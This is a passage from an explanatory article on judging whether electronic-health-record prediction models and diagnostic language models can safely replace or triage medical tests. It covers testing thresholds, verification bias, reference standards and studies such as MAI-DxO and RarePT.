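Haemoglobin A1c predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did, but a clinic might still use Delphi-2M to decide who needs the blood test. Whether that is safe depends on who has the test now, what happens to the patients who go without it, and how much harm a late diagnosis does. A hospital has to settle these points separately for each test, and should do so before looking at a model's accuracy.

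### A written statement of use

Most of this fits in a short written statement that names the patients, the test and the decision that follows from the score. An invented statement for diabetes might read:

> The patients are adults aged 45 to 70 who have at least two years of records at this practice, no diabetes code, and a routine haemoglobin A1c test due. The model scores them a week before the appointment. Patients who score below the cut-off skip the test this year, and the model scores them again in 12 months. Those above it have the test as usual, and doctors treat only patients whose test is positive.

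Researchers then know in which patients to measure the miss rate. They also know that a patient whose disease was missed would wait a year or more for another chance at diagnosis, unless symptoms appeared first, and that nobody would start treatment because of a score alone.

The statement should also describe current practice, because the same model can reduce or increase the number of tests. If the hospital in the worked example now tests all 10,000 patients, testing only the 1,000 the model flags would save 9,000 tests. If it tests nobody, the same policy adds 1,000 tests, and up to 120 patients learn of a disease that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Most hospitals fall between the two, since doctors test patients who have symptoms or obvious risk factors. The patients with the lowest scores may be the ones doctors were not going to test, in which case skipping their tests saves nothing.

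CLDD has one rule for all 2,000 codes, which is to run confirmatory tests for the top few suggestions. This rule is hard to turn into statements of use because the codes differ in what tests they have. Type 2 diabetes has an obvious test. Heart failure has several, including a blood test and an ultrasound scan, so a hospital would have to decide which of them the model makes unnecessary. Do-not-resuscitate status has no test to replace.

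### Replacement, triage and add-on

In a 2006 *BMJ* paper, Patrick Bossuyt and colleagues distinguished three roles for a new test: replacement, triage and add-on. These roles also apply to a model that reads health records.

When a model replaces a test, patients no longer get that test, and doctors treat those the model flags and reassure the rest. The model therefore has to be about as accurate as the test both at finding disease and at excluding it, or so much cheaper or safer that the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Suppose the existing test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. Among the 10,000 patients in the example, it would find 190 of the 200 cases and raise 490 false alarms. The model finds only 120 cases and raises 880 false alarms.

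In triage, the model runs first and decides who has the test. Doctors treat only patients who test positive, so a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary test. How accurate the model must be depends on how many patients have the test today. If every patient has it, triage takes it away from the patients the model doesn't flag, so the disease must be very rare among them. If few patients have it, the model only needs to flag people whose risk is high enough to justify testing. Low sensitivity is then tolerable because the patients the model misses are no worse off than before, provided that a low score doesn't lead doctors to dismiss symptoms they would otherwise have investigated.

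Specificity matters most for an add-on, which runs after the usual tests and can lead doctors to reopen cases they had closed. Suppose all 10,000 patients have had the test, and 9,320 tested negative, including ten who have the disease. If the model worked as well on those ten as on everyone else, it would flag six of them, along with 836 people without the disease. Doctors would have to reopen about 140 cases to find one missed diagnosis. If the model's specificity were 99% instead of 91%, they would have to reopen about 17.

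Most published models, including ZCoR-IPF and Delphi-2M, support triage only. The Polsky Center lists uses for ZeBRA that include screening for dementia in primary care, choosing patients to refer to specialists and finding candidates for drug trials. None of these involves dropping a confirmatory test, and ZeBRA's accuracy would not support doing so. Its sensitivity one year ahead was 42% in All of Us, so an unflagged volunteer's odds of a diagnosis were still about 61% of what they had been before the score (a miss rate of 0.58 divided by a specificity of 0.95).

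CLDD's scheme is also triage, but it removes tests, so its developers would need to know the miss rate among the diseases it ranks lower.

### The testing threshold

The highest acceptable miss rate depends on the disease and the test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a way to calculate this limit in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. In their method, a doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, test and treat if the result is positive, or treat without testing. The best choice depends on the probability p that the patient has the disease.

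The calculation needs five quantities: the benefit of treating someone who has the disease (B), the harm of treating someone who does not (H), the burden of the test (T), and the test's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). T can include the test's cost, discomfort, radiation and any complications. B, H and T can be in any unit, such as days of healthy life, as long as all three use the same one.

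If doing nothing counts as zero, the average value of treating straight away is

$$pB - (1-p)H$$

and the average value of testing first is

$$p\,Se\,B - (1-p)(1-Sp)H - T$$

In the second expression, only the share Se of sick patients gets the benefit, only the share 1 − Sp of healthy patients suffers the harm, and everyone bears the burden of the test. Testing is better than doing nothing when this value is above zero. Gathering the terms that contain p gives the testing threshold:

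$$p > \frac{(1-Sp)H + T}{Se\,B + (1-Sp)H}$$

Treating without a test is better than testing when the first expression is larger than the second, which gives an upper limit:

$$p > \frac{Sp\,H - T}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)B}$$

For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and with B = 100, H = 5 and T = 1, the testing threshold is 1.25 / 95.25, or about 1.3%. The upper limit is 3.75 / 9.75, or about 38%. So doctors should neither test nor treat a patient whose probability of disease is below 1.3%, test between 1.3% and 38%, and treat without testing above 38%.

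The lower figure can be checked by imagining 1,000 patients who each have a 1.3% risk of disease. Testing them does 1,000 units of harm. About 49 healthy patients get a false positive result and unnecessary treatment, which does another 247 units of harm. The test finds about 12.5 of the 13 sick patients, and treating them gives about 1,247 units of benefit, which equals the total harm. At any lower risk, testing does more harm than good.

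The upper limit exists because tests miss cases too. When a disease is likely and its treatment fairly harmless, a false negative can do more damage than unnecessary treatment. Doctors may still want the test when the probability of disease is above 38%, because the formula leaves out what a scan shows about the disease's location or stage.

The benefit B is the hardest quantity to estimate. Patients who skip a test may still get a diagnosis later, when symptoms appear, so B should be the advantage of finding the disease now rather than then. For a slow disease that responds as well to late treatment as to early, that advantage may be close to zero, and testing people without symptoms would not be worthwhile at any realistic risk of disease. A hospital should fix B, H and T before it measures a model's miss rate, so that it cannot adjust them until the model passes.

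### Is a miss rate of 0.89% low enough?

In the worked example, 0.89% of unflagged patients have the disease, which is below 1.3%, so on these figures they can skip the test. Flagged patients have a 12% chance of disease, well above 1.3% and well below 38%, so they still need the test. The model is therefore best used for triage, to decide who gets the test.

One can also add up the benefits and harms of each policy for all 10,000 patients, assuming the test works equally well in flagged and unflagged patients.

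| Policy | Tests | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test everyone | 10,000 | 190 | 490 | 6,550 |
| Model replaces the test | 0 | 120 | 880 | 7,600 |
| Model chooses who has the test | 1,000 | 114 | 44 | 10,180 |

Triage has the highest net benefit. Replacing the test does better than testing everyone, even though the model is much less accurate than the test. Testing everyone subtracts 10,000 units from the net benefit, whereas the 880 unnecessary treatments subtract only 4,400 because H is small. H would be far larger for a treatment such as chemotherapy, and replacing the test would then do badly. At H = 20, the net benefit of replacement is −5,600.

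These results depend heavily on how dangerous the disease is. If the benefit of treatment doubles to B = 200, testing everyone yields 25,550 and triage only 21,580. The next table gives the testing threshold for several diseases and tests, with H still at 5 and both accuracy figures at 95%.

| Disease and test | B | T | Testing threshold | Unflagged patients at 0.89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 1 | 1.31% | Skip the test |
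| Benefit of treatment twice as large | 200 | 1 | 0.66% | Test |
| Benefit of treatment ten times as large | 1,000 | 1 | 0.13% | Test |
| Test with a tenth of the burden | 100 | 0.1 | 0.37% | Test |
| Test with three times the burden | 100 | 3 | 3.41% | Skip the test |

The model is no longer the better choice once B passes about 148. At B = 1,000, a model that flags 1,000 of the 10,000 patients could miss only about 12 of the 200 who are sick and still be the better choice, which requires a sensitivity of about 94%. The model in the example has a sensitivity of 60%.

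The acceptable risk of a miss also depends on the burden of the test. A cheap, safe blood test is worth doing even when a patient's risk of disease is low, so a model has to be very accurate before patients can skip it. Models could help more by replacing tests that are expensive, invasive or scarce. Diabetes, which many papers use as an example, is therefore one of the less promising targets, at least where clinics can easily get the blood test.

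The average risk among unflagged patients can also be low even though some of them should have the test. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged patients with the highest scores include 40 of the 80 missed cases. Their risk is 4%, three times the threshold, while the risk of the remaining 8,000 is 0.5%. It would be better to lower the cut-off and test those 1,000 too. Ideally, the hospital sets the cut-off at the score where a patient's own risk reaches the testing threshold, but this is only possible if the model's scores correspond to real probabilities, and CLDD's scores do not.

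The threshold also applies to positive findings, so treating flagged patients without a test would require a positive predictive value above 38%. With 2% of patients affected, the model would have to multiply a flagged patient's odds of disease by about 31. The model in the example multiplies them by less than 7.

### Using records to choose who has a heart trace

A hospital can keep its tests and use health records only to decide who gets the cheapest one. *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* (Xi, 2026) describes a model for structural heart disease (faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers), which doctors usually confirm with an ultrasound scan. The model combines health records with electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity, to select suitable patients and screen them for the disease. An ECG takes a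 few minutes and costs little.

Using records to select patients makes the later tests more efficient but misses more cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have structural heart disease, and a program that reads ECGs has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If records pick out 2,000 people, including 160 of the 200 cases, the figures are as follows.

| | ECGs | Ultrasound scans | Cases found | Cases missed |
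|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG for everyone | 10,000 | 1,160 | 180 | 20 |
| ECG for those selected from records | 2,000 | 328 | 144 | 56 |

These numbers are invented, but any such scheme involves a similar trade-off. Selecting patients cuts the number of scans per case found from 6.4 to 2.3. To find the other 36 cases, a hospital would need 8,000 more ECGs and 832 more scans, or about 222 ECGs and 23 scans per case. That might well be worthwhile for a serious, treatable valve disease. Because an ECG is cheap, it is a good test to give to selected patients, but withholding it from the rest is also harder to justify.

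### Language models that order fewer tests

Doctors already use short decision rules to spare some patients a scan. Several groups are now trying to reduce testing by letting a model choose each patient's tests one at a time. In Healthbeat's *Emory researcher explains how ‘frugal’ AI could reshape global public health*, Anant Madabhushi, a bioengineer at Emory University, says his team studied ten diseases common in emergency rooms. He says their algorithm, which had a built-in limit on testing, reached the right diagnosis with only about 10% or 11% of the tests ordered for a patient. That figure doesn't account for tests that doctors order to rule out dangerous alternatives or to check that a treatment is safe, so the other 90% were not necessarily wasted.

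Microsoft has published the most detailed work of this kind. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), and *Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding.
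- One picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases.
- One argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- One looks for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- One checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

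To test the system, Nori and colleagues built a simulation called SDBench from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each simulated case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Each doctor visit costs $300, and most test prices come from the published price list of a large American health system.

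For comparison, 21 general doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases in the same way. The language models attempted all 304 cases. The results below use OpenAI's 2025 model o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| General doctors, no reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
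| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel cost about 70% less than o3 working alone, with no loss of accuracy, but only about 20% less than the doctors. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO first asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test for toxic alcohols, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

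Among models working without the panel, accuracy tended to rise with spending. It was 30% to 50% with minimal testing and 70% to 79% at $4,000 to $7,900 per case. According to Nori and colleagues, the weaker models spent less because they considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one. A hospital that counts only the tests saved therefore cannot tell whether a model chose tests carefully or failed to consider the disease.

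EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures from the *Science* version. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online sources. The 36% figure is the fairer comparison because doctors can normally look things up. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. A version tuned to save money correctly diagnosed 81% of the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

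### What simulated cases leave out

MAI-DxO is impressive at diagnosing seriously ill patients, but skipping tests safely is a different skill, which SDBench measures poorly. Nori and colleagues point out that none of its 304 cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives. The cases also can't show how many people with ordinary symptoms would have a serious disease after the panel decided to stop testing, which is the figure to compare with the testing threshold. Finally, SDBench counts every wrong diagnosis equally, although the testing threshold is lower for more dangerous diseases.

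The test results in the simulation may mislead less often than real ones. When the panel orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the panel was on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers found problems in only eight, and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. But real tests sometimes give misleading results, and a doctor who orders only a few tests has less chance of noticing that one of them is wrong.

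The emergency cases address part of the problem because they are more ordinary. Nori, Daswani and colleagues report in *SDBench* that the benchmark's second source of cases is MIMIC, whose cases are closer in form to discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries once they know what was wrong, and include results only for the tests that someone ordered.

Microsoft will next study MAI-DxO with living patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC records. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that the researchers will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently, according to EconoTimes. Many people in a waiting room have nothing serious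 wrong, so the study could provide the first useful figures on false alarms. To measure misses, the researchers would also need to follow up the patients whom both MAI-DxO and the doctors judged to be well.

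## Finding out who really has the disease

To calculate a miss rate, researchers have to know which unflagged patients are ill. Diagnosis codes are the easiest way to identify them, and the studies of CLDD, ZCoR-IPF, ZeBRA and Delphi-2M all relied mainly on these codes. But a disease that no doctor has found has no code, and if the model overlooks it too, the miss is counted as a correct prediction. Dropping a test would harm these patients, so a claim that a model can replace a test cannot rest on diagnosis codes.

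### Codes against laboratory results

Guo et al. (2024) measured how much codes miss by comparing them with laboratory results for seven conditions that a blood test more or less defines. The study covered 243,922 hospital admissions between June 2018 and August 2022. The patients were children at SickKids hospital in Toronto and children and adults at Stanford Medicine in California.

Each cell in the table shows, on the left, the number of admissions with a moderately or severely abnormal result and, on the right, the number with a code for the condition.

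| Condition | SickKids | Stanford, children | Stanford, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury (high creatinine) | 1,650 / 176 | 1,550 / 1,139 | 11,321 / 9,440 |
| High potassium | 1,939 / 38 | 1,137 / 353 | 4,790 / 2,453 |
| Low blood sugar | 2,084 / 209 | 1,178 / 412 | 7,366 / 1,385 |
| Low sodium | 885 / 388 | 917 / 708 | 15,027 / 5,219 |
| Low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) | 3,346 / 776 | 1,172 / 790 | 2,850 / 1,572 |
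| Anaemia | 17,039 / 974 | 9,429 / 4,238 | 91,276 / 30,935 |
| Low platelets | 4,175 / 192 | 2,349 / 2,132 | 19,327 / 10,334 |

Some coded admissions had no such result, so the right-hand number is the most the codes could have identified. For high potassium at SickKids, the codes identified at most 38 of 1,939, or 2%. Across all conditions, patient groups and levels of severity, the codes had an average sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98%. Even for conditions that a routine blood test reveals, a missing code is weak evidence that the patient did not have the condition.

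Some of the gap is legitimate, since American coders leave out abnormal results that the clinician does not think important, such as a slightly low sodium that corrects itself overnight. That explanation is harder to accept for severely high potassium, which can stop the heart, but at most 38 of the 810 SickKids admissions with this condition had a code for it.

The diagnosis codes used to judge a model also vary between hospitals. The children at Stanford and SickKids were similar in age, sex and death rate, yet the odds of a code were between 2.2 times (low neutrophils) and 18.4 times (high potassium) as high at Stanford. The odds of a moderately abnormal laboratory result were only 0.9 to 2.5 times as high. Guo et al. suggest that Canadian and American coding practices differ. A model scored against each hospital's own codes could therefore look better at one hospital than the other solely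 because of how they code.

### How selective testing hides missed cases

Laboratory results are a better reference standard than diagnosis codes, but they exist only for patients someone chose to test. SickKids ran fewer tests per day than Stanford, and a child whose potassium was not measured is counted as normal in the table. When patients who receive the reference test have systematically different scores from those who do not, the accuracy figures have verification bias.

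The error can be large, as the worked example of 10,000 patients shows, in which the model flags 120 of the 200 sick patients. Suppose the clinicians never see the model's scores. They still suspect many of the same patients, because they read the same histories, and they test 50% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others.

| | Tested | Disease found | No disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,000) | 500 | 60 | 440 |
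| Not flagged (9,000) | 450 | 4 | 446 |

A researcher now has 64 confirmed cases, and the model flagged 60 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. The true sensitivity is 60%, because the calculation leaves out the 136 sick patients who have not been tested, and the model did not flag more than half of them.

The other measures depend on how the researcher treats the 9,050 untested patients. The researcher can leave them out or count them as healthy, as scoring a model against diagnosis codes effectively does.

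| | True value | Untested patients left out | Untested patients counted as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 94% | 94% |
| Specificity | 91% | 50% | 91% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Miss rate | 0.89% | 0.89% | 0.04% |

Counting untested patients as healthy does the most to undermine a claim that the model can replace a test, because it makes the miss rate look about twenty times lower than it is. For the disease with a testing threshold of 0.13%, the model would seem to be well below the threshold, when its true miss rate is nearly seven times too high. Leaving untested patients out gives the right miss rate here only because the example assumes that clinicians chose the 450 unflagged patients they tested more or less at random.

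Verification bias is common and easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review in which 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals had verification bias, and another in which 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease had it.

### Weighting the tested patients

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a simple correction. Clinicians tested half of the flagged patients, so each tested patient stands for two. They tested one in twenty of the unflagged patients, so each of those stands for twenty. In symbols, if $a$ and $c$ are the cases found among flagged and unflagged patients, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the shares of each group that had the test,

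$$\text{Corrected sensitivity} = \frac{a/f_1}{a/f_1 + c/f_0} = \frac{60/0.5}{60/0.5 + 4/0.05} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%$$

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example from cancer screening. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan and 75 of those agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with a normal scan have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among those who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. Correcting for the people who had no biopsy changes these to 57% and 91%, so the scan is worse at detecting cancer than the raw figures suggest and better at identifying people without it.

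The correction assumes that, within each group, a patient's chance of being tested doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill. Clinicians usually violate this assumption because they try to test the patients most likely to be ill. Suppose they choose which 450 unflagged patients to test using symptoms that are missing from the coded record, and so find 20 of the 80 cases instead of four. The formula scales those 20 up to 400 and gives a sensitivity of 23%. It can also overestimate sensitivity. If the unflagged patients who are ill tend to see a doctor rarely, testing might find only one case, and the formula would give a sensitivity of 86%.

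Researchers can reduce this problem by working out the weights separately for groups of patients who are alike in other ways. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version for breast cancer that accounts for imaging and clinical findings. This approach works if the recorded findings capture everything that both influenced the decision to test and is related to the disease, but records usually omit a doctor's impression that a patient looked unwell. No version works for a group in which nobody was tested, because there are no test results to weight.

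A second weakness is that the corrected estimate can depend on a few patients. In the example, finding three unflagged cases instead of four would raise the corrected sensitivity to 67%, and finding five would lower it to 55%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUC of 0.750, in which 10% had the reference test and people with higher scores were more likely to have it. They repeated the selection 2,000 times. The corrected AUC was right on average, but the middle 95% of results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, about as wide as if everyone had been tested in a study of 100 people. With 60% tested, the range narrowed to between 0.713 and 0.786.

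They found the same fragility in published studies. A 2004 study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the women who tested negative and then had the reference test turned out to be ill. If one of them had been ill, the figure would have dropped to 70%. The estimate from a heart scan study with 32 known missed cases was much more stable, since eight more or seven fewer would have changed the sensitivity by only about three percentage points. A model good enough to rule out disease will miss few cases, so the correction is least reliable for the kind of model a hospital would most like to use it on.

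### Heart attacks in patients whom nobody tested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, faced the same gap in a study of 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict whether a test would find a blocked coronary artery. The test was either a stress test or cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries and looks for the blockage on X-ray. They used the remaining third to check whether doctors were testing the right people.

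For tests that doctors already order, researchers can use the recorded results to see how often testing low-risk patients finds disease, without guessing about untested patients. Using this method, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, although testing as a whole looked reasonable at $89,714. In the worked example, the comparable group is the 450 unflagged patients whom clinicians tested. Cancelling those tests would have missed four cases, regardless of how many of the other 8,550 unflagged patients had the disease.

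A hospital can therefore start fairly safely by using the model only to cancel tests that doctors have already decided to order, because it can estimate from past results how many cases the model would miss. It can't rely on that estimate if it uses the model to reassure patients whom doctors would not have tested, or to replace a routine test that everyone is due.

It was harder to determine which untested patients had the disease. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not fill in the missing results with the model's own predictions, because the doctors had better reasons for not testing than the model's inputs showed. For some patients, they also had the electrocardiogram, which the doctors had seen but the main model had not. Adding it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, and for every one of the untested patients with the highest predicted risk.

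Instead, they looked at what happened to untested patients in the 30 days after the visit. Those with high predicted risk had major heart problems at rates well above the level at which existing guidelines recommend testing, and a third of those events ended in death. They also compared shifts, since some shifts have higher testing rates and which shift a patient gets depends mostly on the time of arrival. Among high-risk patients, those who came during the highest-testing shifts had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the following year, a reduction of 32%. This is strong evidence that some untested patients had blockages that treatment would have helped.

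Follow-up works well for heart attacks because a missed one tends to become apparent within weeks. Missed diabetes or early dementia can go undetected for years, and may never appear in the records if the patient changes hospital.

### Four ways to get an answer

Researchers can give everyone the reference test, give it to a random sample, ask experts to read the charts, or look for indirect signs that the flagged patients are ill. The costs in the table are for the worked example.

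| Method | Cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 10,000 tests | Sensitivity, specificity and miss rate, apart from the test's own errors |
| Test a random sample of both groups | Perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 tests | The same, with a margin of error |
| Expert chart review | Several doctors' time, no new tests | Whether the existing record supports the diagnosis |
| Indirect signs, such as later deaths | Access to linked records | Whether flagged patients as a group are sicker than others |

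Testing a random sample of patients uses the same arithmetic as the Begg and Greenes correction, but the researchers set the testing rates themselves, so the correction's central assumption holds by design. If they test 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged patients, they can expect to find about nine cases, each representing nine among all the unflagged patients. The estimate is still imprecise, since nine cases in 1,000 are compatible with anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.7% of unflagged patients having the disease. Patients who decline the test also weaken the design, particularly if they decline because they feel well.

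Researchers need to test people with low scores as well as high scores, because testing only high scorers gives the model's positive predictive value but doesn't show how many cases it misses. Testing low scorers is expensive for each case found, since nearly all of them will test negative. When the reference test is invasive, doctors may reasonably refuse to give it to people who seem healthy, and researchers may follow those people up for a year instead. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls the resulting error differential verification bias. It arises when the two groups get different reference tests that would not always agree, and it can make the model look more or less accurate than it is.

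Doctors can check a diagnosis without new tests by reviewing the patient's chart. In *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, Rashidian, Abell-Hart and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the records of 187,187 patients at five American hospitals, then looked at cases where its confident predictions contradicted the diabetes codes. Panels of at least three doctors reviewed 64 of these cases without seeing the codes for that stay or the model's output. They agreed with the model's prediction in 52 cases (81%).

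That is good evidence that the model can spot coding errors, but the doctors were certain in only 39 of the 64 cases. They agreed with the model in 37 of those, but in only 15 of the other 25. Rashidian and colleagues say that low confidence generally meant there was too little evidence in the record, and expertise can't make up for a missing blood test. At one of the five hospitals, not one stay had a haemoglobin A1c result. The doctors also reviewed only disagreements, so they would never have seen patients with undiagnosed diabetes whom the model also missed, and the miss rate depends on how many of those patients there were.

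### RarePT: signs from deaths and blood tests

Indirect signs are well suited to finding rare diseases because testing thousands of people to find one patient is seldom practical. *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease* (Jordan, Vy and Do, 2023) describes RarePT, a transformer trained on UK Biobank records. It covers 155 diagnoses that each appeared in fewer than 1 in 2,000 participants. In training, the researchers removed one diagnosis from a participant's record and had the model predict from the rest of the record whether that diagnosis belonged there. They used 100 people with and 100 without each diagnosis so that common diagnoses would not dominate.

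Some of the 155 "rare diseases" are common conditions that hospitals rarely code, such as gum inflammation and age-related long-sightedness.

For the median diagnosis, flagged participants had 48 times the odds of carrying the diagnosis code that unflagged participants had. In the records of 3.3 million patients at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, the odds were 30.6 times as high, which is impressive for a model trained in another country. Both comparisons only test the model against diagnosis codes, so Jordan and colleagues then looked for independent evidence that flagged people without the code were ill.

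The first check of RarePT's predictions used deaths. For about two-thirds of the diagnoses, people whom RarePT flagged but who had no code for the diagnosis died sooner than unflagged people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, and the median death rate was 2.4 times as high. This is weak confirmation of any particular disease, because RarePT's score comes from a person's other diagnoses, and people with many other diagnoses die sooner anyway.

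The laboratory evidence is better. UK Biobank took blood and other samples from participants when they joined, whether or not a doctor suspected anything, so selective testing could not hide missed cases. It generally did not send the results to participants or their doctors, so the results are unlikely to have influenced the codes. Jordan and colleagues matched 23 of these tests to 32 of the rare diagnoses. Among people without the diagnosis code, abnormal results were more common in the flagged group for 63% of the test-diagnosis pairs. For the median pair, the odds of an abnormal result were 57% higher in the flagged group.

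That effect is real but small. If 5% of unflagged people had an abnormal result, about 7.6% of flagged people would. An abnormal result on one of these tests is also not a diagnosis. A difference between groups confirmed RarePT's inferred diagnoses, but no participant had a diagnostic work-up.

From these data Jordan and colleagues estimate that, for the median disease, 83% of cases in UK Biobank are undiagnosed. They measured how often RarePT flags diagnosed patients and how often it flags "confirmed controls", people whose test result was close to average. Any excess of flags among everyone else they attributed to undiagnosed disease. With invented numbers, suppose RarePT flags 60% of diagnosed patients and 1% of confirmed controls. Among 10,000 other people it flags 160. If $u$ of them are undiagnosed cases, then

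$$0.60\,u + 0.01\,(10{,}000 - u) = 160$$

and $u$ is about 102. The estimate is delicate, though. People with average test results are probably healthier than the rest, so RarePT may wrongly flag the rest more often. If the true false alarm rate among them were 1.5% instead of 1%, $u$ would fall to about 17. Undiagnosed disease is surely common, but 83% is too uncertain to build a screening programme on.

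### The heart failure language model

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct claim in *Large language model detects previously undiagnosed heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*. In this form of heart failure, the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but fills poorly, and its main symptoms, breathlessness and tiredness, are easy to blame on something else. They ran a medical language model, MedGuide-14B, on the records of 24,011 patients with fatty liver disease at three Chinese hospitals. Doctors had diagnosed the heart condition in 3,049 of these patients, and the model identified another 4,226.

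Two cardiologists independently reviewed the records of 500 of these new cases and confirmed 452, or 90.4%. In most of the other 48, the notes did not document enough symptoms. Lu and colleagues call the 90.4% "sensitivity", but it is a positive predictive value, because the model had flagged every patient in the sample. They report no review of the 16,736 patients the model left unflagged, so how many of those patients had the disease is unknown.

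Every patient had already had an ultrasound scan of the heart. MedGuide-14B used the scan's measurements and written report, along with blood results, to look for patients who met the European diagnostic criteria, and the cardiologists confirmed the diagnosis from the same information. The study usefully shows that hospitals may hold thousands of test results that nobody has put together into a diagnosis, but it does not support skipping the scan.

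As indirect evidence, the paper also reports deaths and hospital stays. After 48 months, 18.9% of the patients with a doctor's diagnosis had died, compared with 12.3% of those the model flagged and 4.6% of the rest. This order would be expected if the model had found milder or earlier disease. But the flagged patients were also about five years older than the rest and more often had diabetes and high blood pressure, and the comparison does not adjust for these differences.

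The model caught 2,897 of the 3,049 patients with a diagnosis, a sensitivity of 95%, and the paper gives a specificity of 92.3%. But the specificity depends on what one assumes about the 4,226 new cases, whom doctors had not diagnosed. It would be about 80% if they were all false alarms, and higher than 92.3% if 90% of them are true cases.

### When the reference test is wrong

The worked example has so far assumed a perfect reference test. If the test instead had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, like the one used to calculate the testing threshold, and all 9,000 unflagged patients were tested, it would find 76 of the 80 cases but also give 446 healthy people a false positive result. A researcher who counted every positive result as a case would report a miss rate of 5.8% instead of the true 0.89%.

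If researchers know how accurate the test is, they can work backwards:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1} = \frac{0.058 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.89\%$$

This estimate is very sensitive to the test's specificity. Assuming 94.5% instead of 95% would give about 0.3%. For a rare disease, it is usually better to confirm each positive with a second, different test.

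The standard test for newborn sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fails. Doctors try to grow bacteria from the baby's blood, but some babies appear to have sepsis although nothing grows. Conversely, *Infection or contamination*, an 11-year study of one neonatal intensive care unit, found that a positive culture does not always mean a real infection. A model scored against cultures alone would be marked wrong for finding sick babies whom the culture missed.

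Some studies of sepsis in newborns include cases that cultures did not confirm. *Machine learning models for early sepsis recognition* counted a baby with negative cultures as a case if doctors had given antibiotics for at least 120 hours, which added 265 cases to the 110 with positive cultures. *Predicting risk of early-onset sepsis in low-resource neonatal units*, a study of 18,345 newborns in Harare, combined 253 positive cultures with 664 diagnoses by senior clinicians. Both definitions are reasonable, but most cases in each study depended on doctors' judgment. A model trained on such cases partly learns which babies worry doctors, and it will repeat the doctors' mistakes.

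InfEHR, a system from Mount Sinai, relies even more on judgement. It links each patient's visits, tests, drugs and vital signs into a network of events, learns which patterns accompany a hidden condition, and calibrates its results with a small set of doctor-confirmed cases. According to Mount Sinai's September 2025 press release, *AI System Finds Crucial Clues for Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records*, InfEHR was 12 to 16 times more likely than current methods to identify babies with culture-negative sepsis at two hospital systems. It can also return "not sure" when the record has too little information.

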